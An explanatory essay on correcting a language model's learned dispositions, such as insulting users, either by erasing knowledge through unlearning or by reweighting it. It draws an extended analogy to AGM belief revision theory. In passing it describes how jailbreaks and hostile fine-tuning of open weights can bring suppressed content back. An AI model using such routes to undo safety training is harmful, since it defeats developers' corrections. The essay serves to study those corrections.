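# Correcting a Model's Values by Reweighting or by Erasing What It Has Learned

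## Two ways to correct a model's values

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. Some of that web text is abusive, and the model learns the abuse too. Suppose a model has learned to insult people, for example by mocking a clumsy question, and its developer wants it to stop.

The developer can try to erase what the model has learned about insults, including the words, the ways of combining them, and the patterns of what tends to hurt. Erasing means changing a model so that nobody can recover the target information from its weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. Or the developer can reweight that knowledge so that the model is more likely to write a polite reply than a rude one. Reweighting means changing how strongly learned content influences behaviour while the content stays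 in the model. The "weight" in "reweighting" means influence, so reweighting need not alter the model's weights.

Erasing and reweighting are the ends of a range. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from an already trained model, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, distinguishes three depths. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the content under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, the content grows weaker inside the model but some of it survives. In true forgetting, the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. None of the methods reviewed reaches true forgetting. On the evidence so far, developers who try to erase usually end up reweighting, so the two words have to describe what a correction achieves rather than what the developer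 intended.

### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, so they hold what the model has learned in general. They then stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Activations are the numbers the units compute while the network processes a particular text, so an insulting sentence produces a different pattern of activations from a weather report.

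The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular manner of responding. Post-training then refines the base model for its intended use and gives a chatbot its familiar helpful manner. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as courteous replies to angry customers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they dislike. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes one account in which pretraining teaches a model a range of personas (characters with their own traits that it can simulate), and post-training selects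 and refines one of them, the assistant.

The model learns the insults during pretraining and doesn't store them in a separate file that the developer could later delete. Knowledge in these models is spread across many weights, as Shankar and colleagues stress, and the same weights also hold other knowledge. The weights that help a model use "pig" as an insult may also help it write about farms.

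Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what the activations contain. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and outputs yes or no. Researchers fit the coefficients on labelled examples. If such a simple classifier can tell insulting text from harmless text, the activations must contain that information in a form that is easy to read. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fitted a linear probe to GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, using a collection of 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments they had held back for testing.

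### Facts, skills, dispositions and values

A model can learn facts, skills and dispositions related to insults. One such fact is that a certain word is a slur. The skills include composing a put-down that fits its target and spotting one inside a message that looks friendly. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as insulting users when they make mistakes. Like most adults, a model can have the facts and skills without the disposition.

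Values are harder to define. In people, the word suggests caring about something, and whether a language model can care about anything is disputed. The developer of the rude model doesn't need to resolve that dispute. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers uses "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" similarly in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers stipulates these terms and doesn't claim to have discovered what the model's states really are.

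"Value" can likewise mean a broad disposition. In this sense, a model values courtesy if treating it as favouring courtesy helps to predict what it does in many situations: how it answers a rude customer, which of two draft emails it recommends, what advice it gives about a bully.

Experiments can partly show how steady such values are. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models two questionnaires from human psychology, one of them with 42 questions and 119 possible positions on subjects such as human nature, authority and the purpose of life. Without special instructions, each model's answers were consistent enough across runs for the researchers to tell the models apart. But adding a single sentence before the questions changed the answers. "You are a tax accountant" shifted some positions, and "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" shifted more of them, and by larger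 amounts, especially on moral and social matters. (One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined the second role.) These prompts changed no weights and are about the lightest form of reweighting. Their effect also means that a survey taken in one context may miss what the same model would answer in another.

The line between facts and values is also blurry. Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine two equally helpful assistants that differ only in whether they take human nature to be good or selfish. When a user asks whether to give a second chance to someone who treated them unfairly, one assistant may advise forgiveness and the other caution, so what seems to be a belief about the world affects the advice as a value would.

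Still, the distinction matters for correction, because facts are more or less independent of one another. Someone who knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 can't use that to work out the year of an unrelated event, so a researcher can try to remove one such fact and check whether it has gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, based their formal test for leftover information on this independence. They say the test does not cover a capability such as coding, which is hard to divide into parts that reveal little about one another. Dispositions look at least as hard to divide, since training a model to be rude to customers may well make it ruder to everybody.

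Erasing a disposition is also more ambiguous than erasing a fact. Erasing the disposition to insult could mean removing only the tendency, or also removing all the knowledge it draws on. A model that lost only the tendency would still know how to insult people, and a few examples might be enough to bring the habit back. Removing the knowledge as well would leave the model unable to tell a user that a remark was insulting. Most unlearning experiments concern facts, where this ambiguity hardly arises, so applying their results to values requires some care.

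### Three checks on a correction

Say that the developer fine-tunes the rude model on a few thousand courteous conversations. There are three levels at which to check the result.

The obvious thing to measure is the output. The developer sends the model many provocations and counts the insults in its replies. This takes little work and is close to what users care about. But Deeb and Roger point out that such tests measure a model's propensity to use what it has learned, so they miss knowledge that is present but hidden. A differently worded question or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) may bring that content out.

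A second check is to feed the corrected model insulting and friendly texts and fit a probe to see whether its activations still distinguish them. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, and found that most approximate unlearning methods leave information recoverable in a model's middle layers even when output tests look successful. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something, because information can remain in the weights without showing up in the activations. For example, Deeb and Roger mention that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the activations on harmful prompts, yet jailbreaks still extract the knowledge.

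The remaining check is a relearning test, in which the developer or an attacker briefly fine-tunes the corrected model and watches whether the old content returns. Seeing the insults return proves little by itself, since almost any capable model will learn to insult if someone trains it for long enough. The evidence is how quickly the corrected model learns them compared with another model, ideally one that was never trained on the content.

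The rude model could easily pass the first check and fail the other two. Suppose a thousand provocations produce no insults, but the probe still separates insulting from friendly text as well as it did before the correction. After a few dozen rude conversations, the insults return, much sooner than they would appear in a model trained only on polite text. This example is invented, but Lee and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where training against toxicity bypassed the toxic content without removing it.

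In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran all three checks in one experiment. They trained small models on simple English stories, some of which contained a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing twists. They also trained a control model on stories without twists. Writing twists is a useful stand-in for insulting people because it is a habit of composition rather than a fact, such as a date.

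With one of the recipes, 12% of the stories that the corrected model wrote contained a twist according to an automatic classifier, the same share as for the control. Judged by its output, that model had lost the habit. The probes disagreed. When the researchers had fine-tuned with small adjustments to the weights, no recipe removed a meaningful amount of information about twists from the activations, and larger adjustments removed only somewhat more. Then the researchers trained both models to write twists:

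| Share of stories with a twist | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The corrected model took the lead within 30 steps and lost it by step 3,000. These figures are rough. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may be based on only a few stories, and under another recipe the share rose to 88%, fell to 50% and rose again. However, a steadier measure supports them. The corrected models' error on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

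A quick relapse is a concern whether the developer wanted to erase what the model had learned or only to reweight it. A successful probe is bad news only for a developer who wanted to erase. One who wanted to reweight should expect the probe to succeed, and may be glad of it, because a model that can recognise an insult is more useful than one that cannot.

### What speaks for each

The argument for erasing rests on the possibility that someone other than the developer will change the model. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. Anyone who has the weights can switch off a filter that screens the model's replies and can fine-tune the model in any direction. According to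 the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a safeguard must therefore survive hostile fine-tuning to remain robust once the weights are public. An attacker can bring back reweighted content because it is still in the model, but would have to teach the model erased content afresh.

People can undo a correction without hostile intent. Jain and colleagues warn that a business that fine-tunes a model for an unrelated task can remove its safety training by accident. A developer who had erased the insults would not need to worry that customers' later changes to the model would bring them back.

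Reweighting keeps knowledge that the model may need. A user may forward a colleague's message and ask whether it was meant as an insult. Another may ask for a birthday card with a veiled slur in it, and a model that doesn't recognize the slur will write the card. There is some evidence that this knowledge also makes models easier to control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that small models pretrained on a moderate share of toxic text were better at detecting toxicity and easier to steer away from it. Reweighting also avoids the damage that removal can do to other knowledge and abilities that depend on the same weights. Some forms of reweighting are also easy to apply and undo. For example, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes a method that changes only the numerical form in which a prompt enters the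 model and leaves the weights alone.

How much protection a correction must give depends on the danger. Shankar and colleagues judge that suppression is enough to stop a model reproducing copyrighted text word for word, but that a model must truly forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon. Deeb and Roger favour removal but concede that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. They worry that developers find this difficulty hard to measure and tend to overestimate it.

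Insults do not fit neatly into this scheme. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in themselves because a reader can act on them. Large dictionaries already identify slurs, so the harm comes from a model using them on people. This favours reweighting over erasure for the rude model, provided the correction holds when someone trains the model again.

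## How belief revision theory removes a belief

Removing a belief is hard because beliefs support one another. Gärdenfors, in *Belief Revision*, illustrates this with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together these imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the entries has to go, and logic alone doesn't determine which. If the owner of the database removes the entry about European swans, they must also decide whether to keep weaker claims that followed from it, such as that all European swans except this one are white.

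Belief revision theory is the study of such choices. Its standard version, AGM theory, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory gives an exact account of what "removing" something could mean, and of what else goes or stays when it is removed. It does not describe how a language model works inside, because a model doesn't store a list of sentences.

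According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, revised July 2026), AGM theory grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms, and Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes. Later authors applied the theory to preferences, using sentences of the form "p is at least as good as q". But applying it to norms required extensive changes, and preferences seem to need some too. A disposition to insult people isn't a sentence, so the theory can serve only as an analogy there.

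### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM theory represents what a person believes as a set of sentences, K, called a belief set. The set is closed under logical consequence, meaning it contains every sentence that follows from the sentences in it. Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also believes that Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*. Nobody thinks through all these consequences, and the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading a belief set as what a person is committed to believing. Logicians write Cn(A) for everything that follows from a set of sentences A, so a belief set is any K for which K = Cn(K).

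There are three basic operations on a belief set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. In symbols, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If K already contains not-p, the result is a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting anything new.
- Revision, K * p, adopts p and gives up whatever is necessary to stay consistent.

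The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means not-p. To accept that the bird is not white, the owner of the database first gives up the belief that it is white and then adds the new belief. Contraction is the only difficult step, because expansion involves no choices.

### Six postulates for contraction

AGM theory sets six basic conditions, or postulates, that a contraction should meet.

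| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K ÷ p | The belief p is gone, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Contraction adds no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Giving up something one doesn't believe changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Only the content of p matters, not its wording. |
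| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Removing p and then adding it back restores every original belief. |

The success postulate does not apply to logical truths, such as "it is raining or it is not", because they follow from any set of beliefs and so can't be removed from a logically closed set.

The first five postulates don't prevent needless loss. A person could satisfy all five while responding to doubt about any belief by giving up everything except logical truths. Recovery rules this out, because adding the doubted belief back to those logical truths would not restore the other lost beliefs. Gärdenfors justifies Recovery by a principle of informational economy: information takes effort to acquire, so a person should lose as little of it as possible and should be able to undo a contraction.

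### Choosing what to keep

The postulates constrain the result of a contraction but give no procedure for reaching it. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson supplied a procedure called partial meet contraction. It starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, which logicians call remainders. They are largest in the sense that adding any other sentence from K to a remainder would make it imply p.

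If someone believes p and q, together with their consequences, and wants to give up q, there are two remainders. One contains p and its consequences, and the other contains "p if and only if q" and its consequences. The person can't keep both, because together they imply q.

Maxichoice contraction picks a single remainder every time. This loses the least, but it keeps too much. A person who uses it to revise a belief through the Levi identity ends up with an opinion on every question their language can express. Finding a black swan in a trap would leave them with a settled view on who will win the next election, even though the two are unrelated. Full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders share, which is too little. A person who revises a belief that way is left with only the new belief and its consequences.

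Partial meet contraction lies between the two. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps the beliefs that appear in all of them. An operation on a belief set satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

### Entrenchment

That leaves the question of what makes one remainder better than another. Gärdenfors's answer was to order the beliefs themselves by entrenchment, or how reluctantly a person gives them up. A more entrenched belief is more useful for inquiry or for deciding what to do. A law of nature, for example, should usually outlast a single observation. The notation p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, and p < q means that q is more entrenched. The ordering obeys five postulates:

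- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. Anyone who gives up q must give up p too, so dropping p alone is the smaller change.
- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ (p and q), or q ≤ (p and q). To give up "p and q", it is enough to give up one of the two, so the pair is as entrenched as its weaker member.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly the least entrenched ones.
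- Maximality: only logical truths can be the most entrenched.

With such an ordering in place, one rule settles every contraction. A belief q survives contraction by p when p < (p or q), that is, when p is less entrenched than "p or q". (If p is a logical truth, everything survives.)

Gärdenfors concedes that this comparison is somewhat counterintuitive. Reading "p or q" as the logically equivalent "if not p, then q" makes it easier to follow. When p is removed, the belief q survives if the person holds "if not p, then q" more firmly than p. Contraction by this rule is the same as partial meet contraction with a selection function that follows a transitive preference among remainders. It satisfies the six basic postulates and two more about giving up conjunctions.

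### An example with four possible worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house (p) and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* (q). Between them, these beliefs allow four possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Suppose she ranks them like this, with 0 as the most plausible:

- 0: the car is there and Shakespeare wrote the play (p and q).
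- 1: the car is gone and Shakespeare wrote the play (not-p and q).
- 2: the car is there and someone else wrote the play (p and not-q).
- 3: the car is gone and someone else wrote the play (neither).

The scholar believes whatever is true in every world she regards as open. At the start, only world 0 is open, so she believes both p and q. Contraction opens more worlds, and expansion closes some.

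The ranking also determines how entrenched each belief is. In *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, Rott and Pagnucco (1997) give the rule that a belief's entrenchment is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. The belief about the car is false in worlds 1 and 3, so its entrenchment is 1. The belief about Shakespeare is false in worlds 2 and 3, so its entrenchment is 2. "p or q" is false only in world 3, so its entrenchment is 3.

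Now the scholar reads an article that makes her doubt Shakespeare's authorship, and she contracts by q. To doubt q, she must have at least one world open where q is false. AGM contraction opens the most plausible of these, which is world 2. Worlds 0 and 2 are now open, and the car is outside the house in both, so she still believes p. The entrenchment rule gives the same result, since q (2) is less entrenched than "p or q" (3). If she later decides that Shakespeare did write the play, she closes world 2, which leaves only world 0 open and restores all her original beliefs.

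Rott and Pagnucco proposed an alternative called severe withdrawal. It opens world 2 and every world at least as plausible, including world 1, where the car is gone. With worlds 0, 1 and 2 open, the scholar now believes neither p nor q. She believes only "p or q", which is true in all three. If she adds q back, world 2 closes but worlds 0 and 1 stay open, so she again believes that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* but still has no opinion about her car.

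Apart from logical truths, the scholar started with seven beliefs that differ in content. They fare as follows when she gives up q:

| Belief | Entrenchment | AGM contraction | Severe withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or q | 3 | kept | kept |
| q | 2 | lost | lost |
| If p, then q | 2 | lost | lost |
| p | 1 | kept | lost |
| If q, then p | 1 | kept | lost |
| p and q | 1 | lost | lost |
| p if and only if q | 1 | lost | lost |

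Severe withdrawal follows a simpler rule than AGM contraction. A belief r survives the removal of q when q < r, so only "p or q" survives. The table also shows the result of AGM contraction that led Rott and Pagnucco to this rule. The scholar keeps p, with entrenchment 1, but loses "if p, then q", with entrenchment 2. In terms of worlds, she opens world 2 while keeping the more plausible world 1 closed. Rott and Pagnucco argue that if she takes one world seriously, she should take seriously every world she finds at least as plausible.

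### Why removed beliefs come back

Recovery holds because AGM contraction leaves conditionals behind. Suppose a person believes p and r and contracts by p. Afterwards they still believe "if p, then r", whatever r is. In logic, this conditional is false only when p is true and r is false, so it is true whenever p is false.

The conditional "if p, then r" is still a belief after the contraction because it is true in every open world. In the worlds that were already open, r is true, so the conditional is true. AGM contraction opens only worlds where p is false, and the conditional is true there too. When the person adds p back, p and the conditional together give r. This works for every former belief r, so the whole of K returns. Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, says that contraction satisfies Recovery because these conditionals survive.

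In the scholar's case, the conditional is "if Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then my car is outside". AGM contraction keeps it and severe withdrawal removes it, so only AGM contraction passes the test of adding q back.

AGM contraction removes p in the sense that p no longer follows from anything the person believes. But adding p back also restores whatever disappeared along with it. This should worry a developer who wants to erase something from a model, because erased material should not return so easily. A relearning test can reveal a similar kind of return in a model.

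### Cleopatra and George

Recovery is sometimes desirable. Fermé, Garapa and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance, recovery and recuperation*, repeat an example about a man who believes he has his latchkey, fails to find it in his usual pocket and stops being sure. When he finds it half a second later, his beliefs should return to what they were before he doubted.

Recovery is harder to accept in other cases. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, so the reader gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now add only that belief. Under Recovery, however, the reader also regains the belief that she had a son and a daughter, because the contraction left behind the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, then she had a son and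 a daughter".

In the other standard counterexample to Recovery, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. New information leads them to give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, they again believe that he is a criminal, and Recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer, so they cannot conclude that he is only a shoplifter.

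Defenders of Recovery reply that these stories rely on information the theory leaves out. Makinson argues that a belief set has no record of why a person holds each belief. The reader stopped believing that Cleopatra had children because the book turned out to be fiction, and the theory cannot represent that reason. *Recovery recovered* (2001) offers a different defence. When people name a belief they are giving up, they often mean to give up more than they name, and the context of the conversation shows how much more. On this view, the reader also intends to drop the link between having a child and having one of each sex.

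Both replies are reasonable, but they defend the postulate in a way that makes it less useful. If the reader really means to remove more than "Cleopatra had a child", someone has to specify what else. A developer removing facts from a model would face the same task, since the list of facts to remove would have to include anything that lets an attacker work out the others.

### Ways to avoid Recovery, and their price

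Core-retainment, a seemingly milder alternative to Recovery, lets a person drop a belief only if it somehow helps to imply the belief they are removing. On belief sets, any operation that satisfies core-retainment also satisfies Recovery. This is because "If p, then r" never helps anyone to derive p. If some beliefs imply p with its help, they already imply p without it. So a person removing p must keep every conditional of this form that they believe, and if they later add p back, they can derive every belief they lost.

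**Severe withdrawal** gets rid of the conditionals by removing every belief that is no more entrenched than p. It works well in the Cleopatra example. Suppose the reader ranks "a son only" and "a daughter only" as more plausible than "no child". A reader who comes to treat "no child" as possible then treats the other two as possible as well, and on later learning that Cleopatra had a child, is undecided about its sex.

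A drawback of this method is a property called expulsiveness. For any two beliefs p and r that are not logical truths, removing p also removes r, or removing r also removes p. This is because r survives the removal of p only if p < r, p survives the removal of r only if r < p, and both can't be true. The property holds even if the beliefs are unrelated. The scholar can stop believing that her car is outside and keep her view of Shakespeare, but she can't give up her view of Shakespeare and still believe that her car is outside. Rott and Pagnucco accept that this is undesirable and call it a "bitter pill".

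After severe withdrawal of q, the scholar still believes "p or q". She can therefore infer that her car is outside the house if she learns that Shakespeare did not write *The Tempest*, but she can infer nothing about the car if she learns that he did. Rott and Pagnucco prove that severe withdrawal and its matching AGM contraction always produce the same revisions through the Levi identity, so the two differ only when a person gives up a belief and puts nothing in its place.

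**Belief bases** avoid Recovery because they need not be logically closed. A belief base contains the sentences a person believes independently, such as "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*". It leaves out sentences the person believes only because they follow from those, such as "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". Contraction removes sentences from the base, and any beliefs that no longer follow from the remaining sentences are lost too.

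Levi's example of a coin shows the effect. A person's base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". The second belief implies the first, so removing the first removes the second too. If the person then adds the first belief back, the second does not return, because nothing in the base links the toss to the result. Contraction on the full belief set would have preserved "if the coin was tossed, it landed heads". The beliefs about Cleopatra's son and daughter do not return for the same reason, provided that the base lists them separately. A postulate called Relevance replaces Recovery in preventing needless loss.

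A drawback of revising a belief base is that the result depends on how the base is written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. In Abe's base these are separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

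What gets removed also depends on how the base divides beliefs into sentences. If the scholar's base held the single sentence "my car is outside and Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*", doubts about Shakespeare would also remove the belief about the car. That may be tolerable for a database, whose owner can inspect the entries, but there is no agreed way to tell which parts of a language model's knowledge are basic.

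Later withdrawal operators still use belief sets but are meant to remove fewer beliefs than severe withdrawal does. Fermé proposed semi-contraction, which is designed to remove one offending conditional. A selection function picks a belief y that was lost in contracting by p, and the person keeps only the beliefs that survive both that contraction and a contraction by "if p, then y". In the Cleopatra example, y would be "she had a son and a daughter", so the person would also give up the troublesome conditional "if p, then she had a son and a daughter".

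The result now depends on which y the function selects. When the scholar gives up q, she loses four beliefs: q, "if p, then q", "p and q", and "p if and only if q". If the function selects either of the first two, the extra step changes nothing, and the result is ordinary AGM contraction. If it selects either of the others, she is left with only "p or q", as in severe withdrawal, and again loses her belief about her car.

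Fermé and colleagues' 2024 paper develops ring withdrawal, which they credit to their co-author Abhaya Nayak. To remove p, a person finds the most plausible worlds where p is false and opens every world of the same rank, including any where p is true. More plausible worlds that were closed stay closed, whereas severe withdrawal opens them too. Ring withdrawals are not in general expulsive, and they can violate Recovery. They also fit Lindström and Rabinowicz's proposal that any reasonable contraction should keep at least as much as severe withdrawal and at most as much as AGM contraction (described in Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2016, *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*).

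However, ring withdrawal avoids Recovery only when some worlds are tied. No two worlds share a rank in the scholar's ranking, so ring withdrawal gives the same result as AGM contraction. The ties must also be between the right worlds. If the reader ranks "a son only" and "a daughter only" equal to each other but above "no child", ring withdrawal adds only the world with no child to those the reader considers possible. On hearing that Cleopatra had a child, the reader then believes again that she had both a son and a daughter. The counterexample disappears if all three worlds are equally plausible, but nothing in the story requires that.

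Sven Ove Hansson's descriptor revision is a more radical proposal that does without remainders and worlds. It treats contraction as choosing, from the complete belief sets a person could end up with, one that does not contain p. Recovery does not hold in this framework. The drawback seems to be that somebody has to specify in advance which belief sets are available and which of them is the best choice, and much of the original problem was how to decide this.

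The July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes constructing a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery as an open issue. It calls severe withdrawal arguably the most plausible attempt so far, but severe withdrawal has the property of expulsiveness, which the encyclopedia rejects as highly implausible. After four decades of work, logicians have no agreed way to remove a belief from a closed set that keeps unrelated beliefs in place and does not automatically restore everything removed with the belief when it is added back.

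## How belief revision theory changes a belief's rank without removing it

Some operations in belief revision theory keep all the possibilities and change only how a person ranks them. They are the closest thing in logic to reweighting. The scholar with the four possible worlds can again serve as an example. She believes that her car is in front of the house (p) and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* (q), and she would give up p more readily than q.

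### Revision as a new order of worlds

So far the scholar has only doubted Shakespeare's authorship. Suppose she now reads proof that someone else wrote the play, so she has to revise by not-q. She rules out both worlds in which Shakespeare is the author and treats only the more plausible of the other two as possible. In that world the car is in front of the house, so she still believes it is there. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that choosing the most plausible worlds in this way gives the same revisions as following an entrenchment ordering.

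This rule determines what she believes now. As Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, it leaves open how she should rank the worlds she has rejected, and she will need that ranking when she next gets news. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this gap in 1997 with a framework in which a person has an epistemic state, which contains a belief set and whatever guides later changes, such as a ranking of worlds. Two people can then have the same beliefs and still react differently to the same unexpected news.

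### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for someone who first learns a and then learns b. K here stands for the whole epistemic state.

| Postulate | In symbols | Effect on beliefs | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If b implies a, then (K * a) * b = K * b | More specific news makes earlier, vaguer news redundant. | Worlds where a is true keep their order among themselves. |
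| DP2 | If b implies ¬a, then (K * a) * b = K * b | News that contradicts earlier news cancels it. | Worlds where a is false keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3 | If a ∈ K * b, then a ∈ (K * a) * b | If b alone would make the person believe a, they also believe a after learning a and then b. | A world where a is true stays ahead of any world it was ahead of where a is false. |
| DP4 | If ¬a ∉ K * b, then ¬a ∉ (K * a) * b | If b alone would leave a possible, a is still possible after learning a and then b. | A world where a is true does not fall behind one where a is false if it started level or ahead. |

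When someone learns a, the worlds where a is true may move forward past the others, but nothing else in the ordering may change. The worlds that fall back stay in the same order relative to one another, which preserves the distinctions the person drew among them.

DP2 makes a correction easy to reverse. Suppose the proof turns out to be a forgery and the scholar learns that Shakespeare wrote the play after all. She then has the beliefs she would have if she had never read the proof. She regains all her original beliefs, as she would under Recovery, no matter how far she had demoted the worlds in which Shakespeare wrote the play.

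The postulate DP2 has an odd consequence. Suppose a woman believes that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* until a newspaper reports, as a single piece of news, that someone else wrote it and that her car was stolen. She believes the report, then sees her car outside. This contradicts the report as a whole, so DP2 requires her to drop all of it and credit Shakespeare again, even though seeing her car is no evidence about who wrote the play. Some logicians reject DP2 because of cases like this.

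### Natural and lexicographic revision

The postulates allow many ways of reordering worlds, and Booth and Meyer identify the two extremes. Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, changes the order as little as possible by moving only the best not-q world to the front. Lexicographic revision, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, changes the order as much as the postulates allow by moving all the not-q worlds ahead of all the q worlds.

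| Place | At the start | After natural revision by not-q | After lexicographic revision by not-q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car there, Shakespeare | Car there, someone else | Car there, someone else |
| 2 | Car gone, Shakespeare | Car there, Shakespeare | Car gone, someone else |
| 3 | Car there, someone else | Car gone, Shakespeare | Car there, Shakespeare |
| 4 | Car gone, someone else | Car gone, someone else | Car gone, Shakespeare |

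Either way, the scholar now believes that her car is outside and that someone else wrote the play, and nobody could tell from her answers about either subject which method she had used. Then she looks out of the window and sees that the car has gone. If she used natural revision, the most plausible world without the car is one where Shakespeare wrote the play, so she returns to her old belief. Under lexicographic revision, the most plausible such world has another author, so she still believes that someone else wrote it.

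The belief returns because natural revision preserves as many conditional beliefs as it can, which are beliefs about what would be true if something else were true. At the start, the scholar believed that if her car were gone, Shakespeare would still have written the play. Natural revision kept that conditional belief, so when she came to believe her car was gone, she again believed that Shakespeare wrote the play.

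Reweighting can be shallow or deep in the same way. The rude model gives every possible reply some probability, so we can rank its replies to a clumsy question from most to least likely. A shallow correction would move one courteous reply to the top and leave the rest of the order unchanged. If a user then ruled out that reply, perhaps by forbidding apologies, the next most likely reply could be an insult. A deep correction would rank every courteous reply above every insulting one. Both corrections leave the insults in the model, and a developer who reads only the model's top-ranked replies cannot tell which correction was made.

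Darwiche and Pearl argued against natural revision. In their example, someone sees a strange animal and takes it for a bird. As it comes closer, they see that it is red. An expert then tells them that it isn't a bird. Natural revision makes them stop believing that the animal is red, even though being red has nothing to do with being a bird. Booth and Meyer therefore add the condition that if someone who learned only b would not rule out a, then someone who learns a and then b should still believe a. Lexicographic revision satisfies this condition, but natural revision violates it.

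Research on learning also counts against very small changes. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, cites work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets on which revision methods lead to the truth as observations accumulate. Under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision can solve every problem that any method can solve, while natural revision, which changes the ranking as little as possible, in general cannot.

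Lexicographic revision favours the most recent information, even when older information is better. Booth and Meyer imagine a visitor to a wildlife park who sees that a distant creature is red. A local says that if it is red, it's a bird. When the creature comes closer, it is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes the visitor keep the local's rule and conclude that the creature was never red, whereas most people would still believe it was red and drop the rule. Deep corrections to a model face a similar problem, because the last person to train the model may be an attacker.

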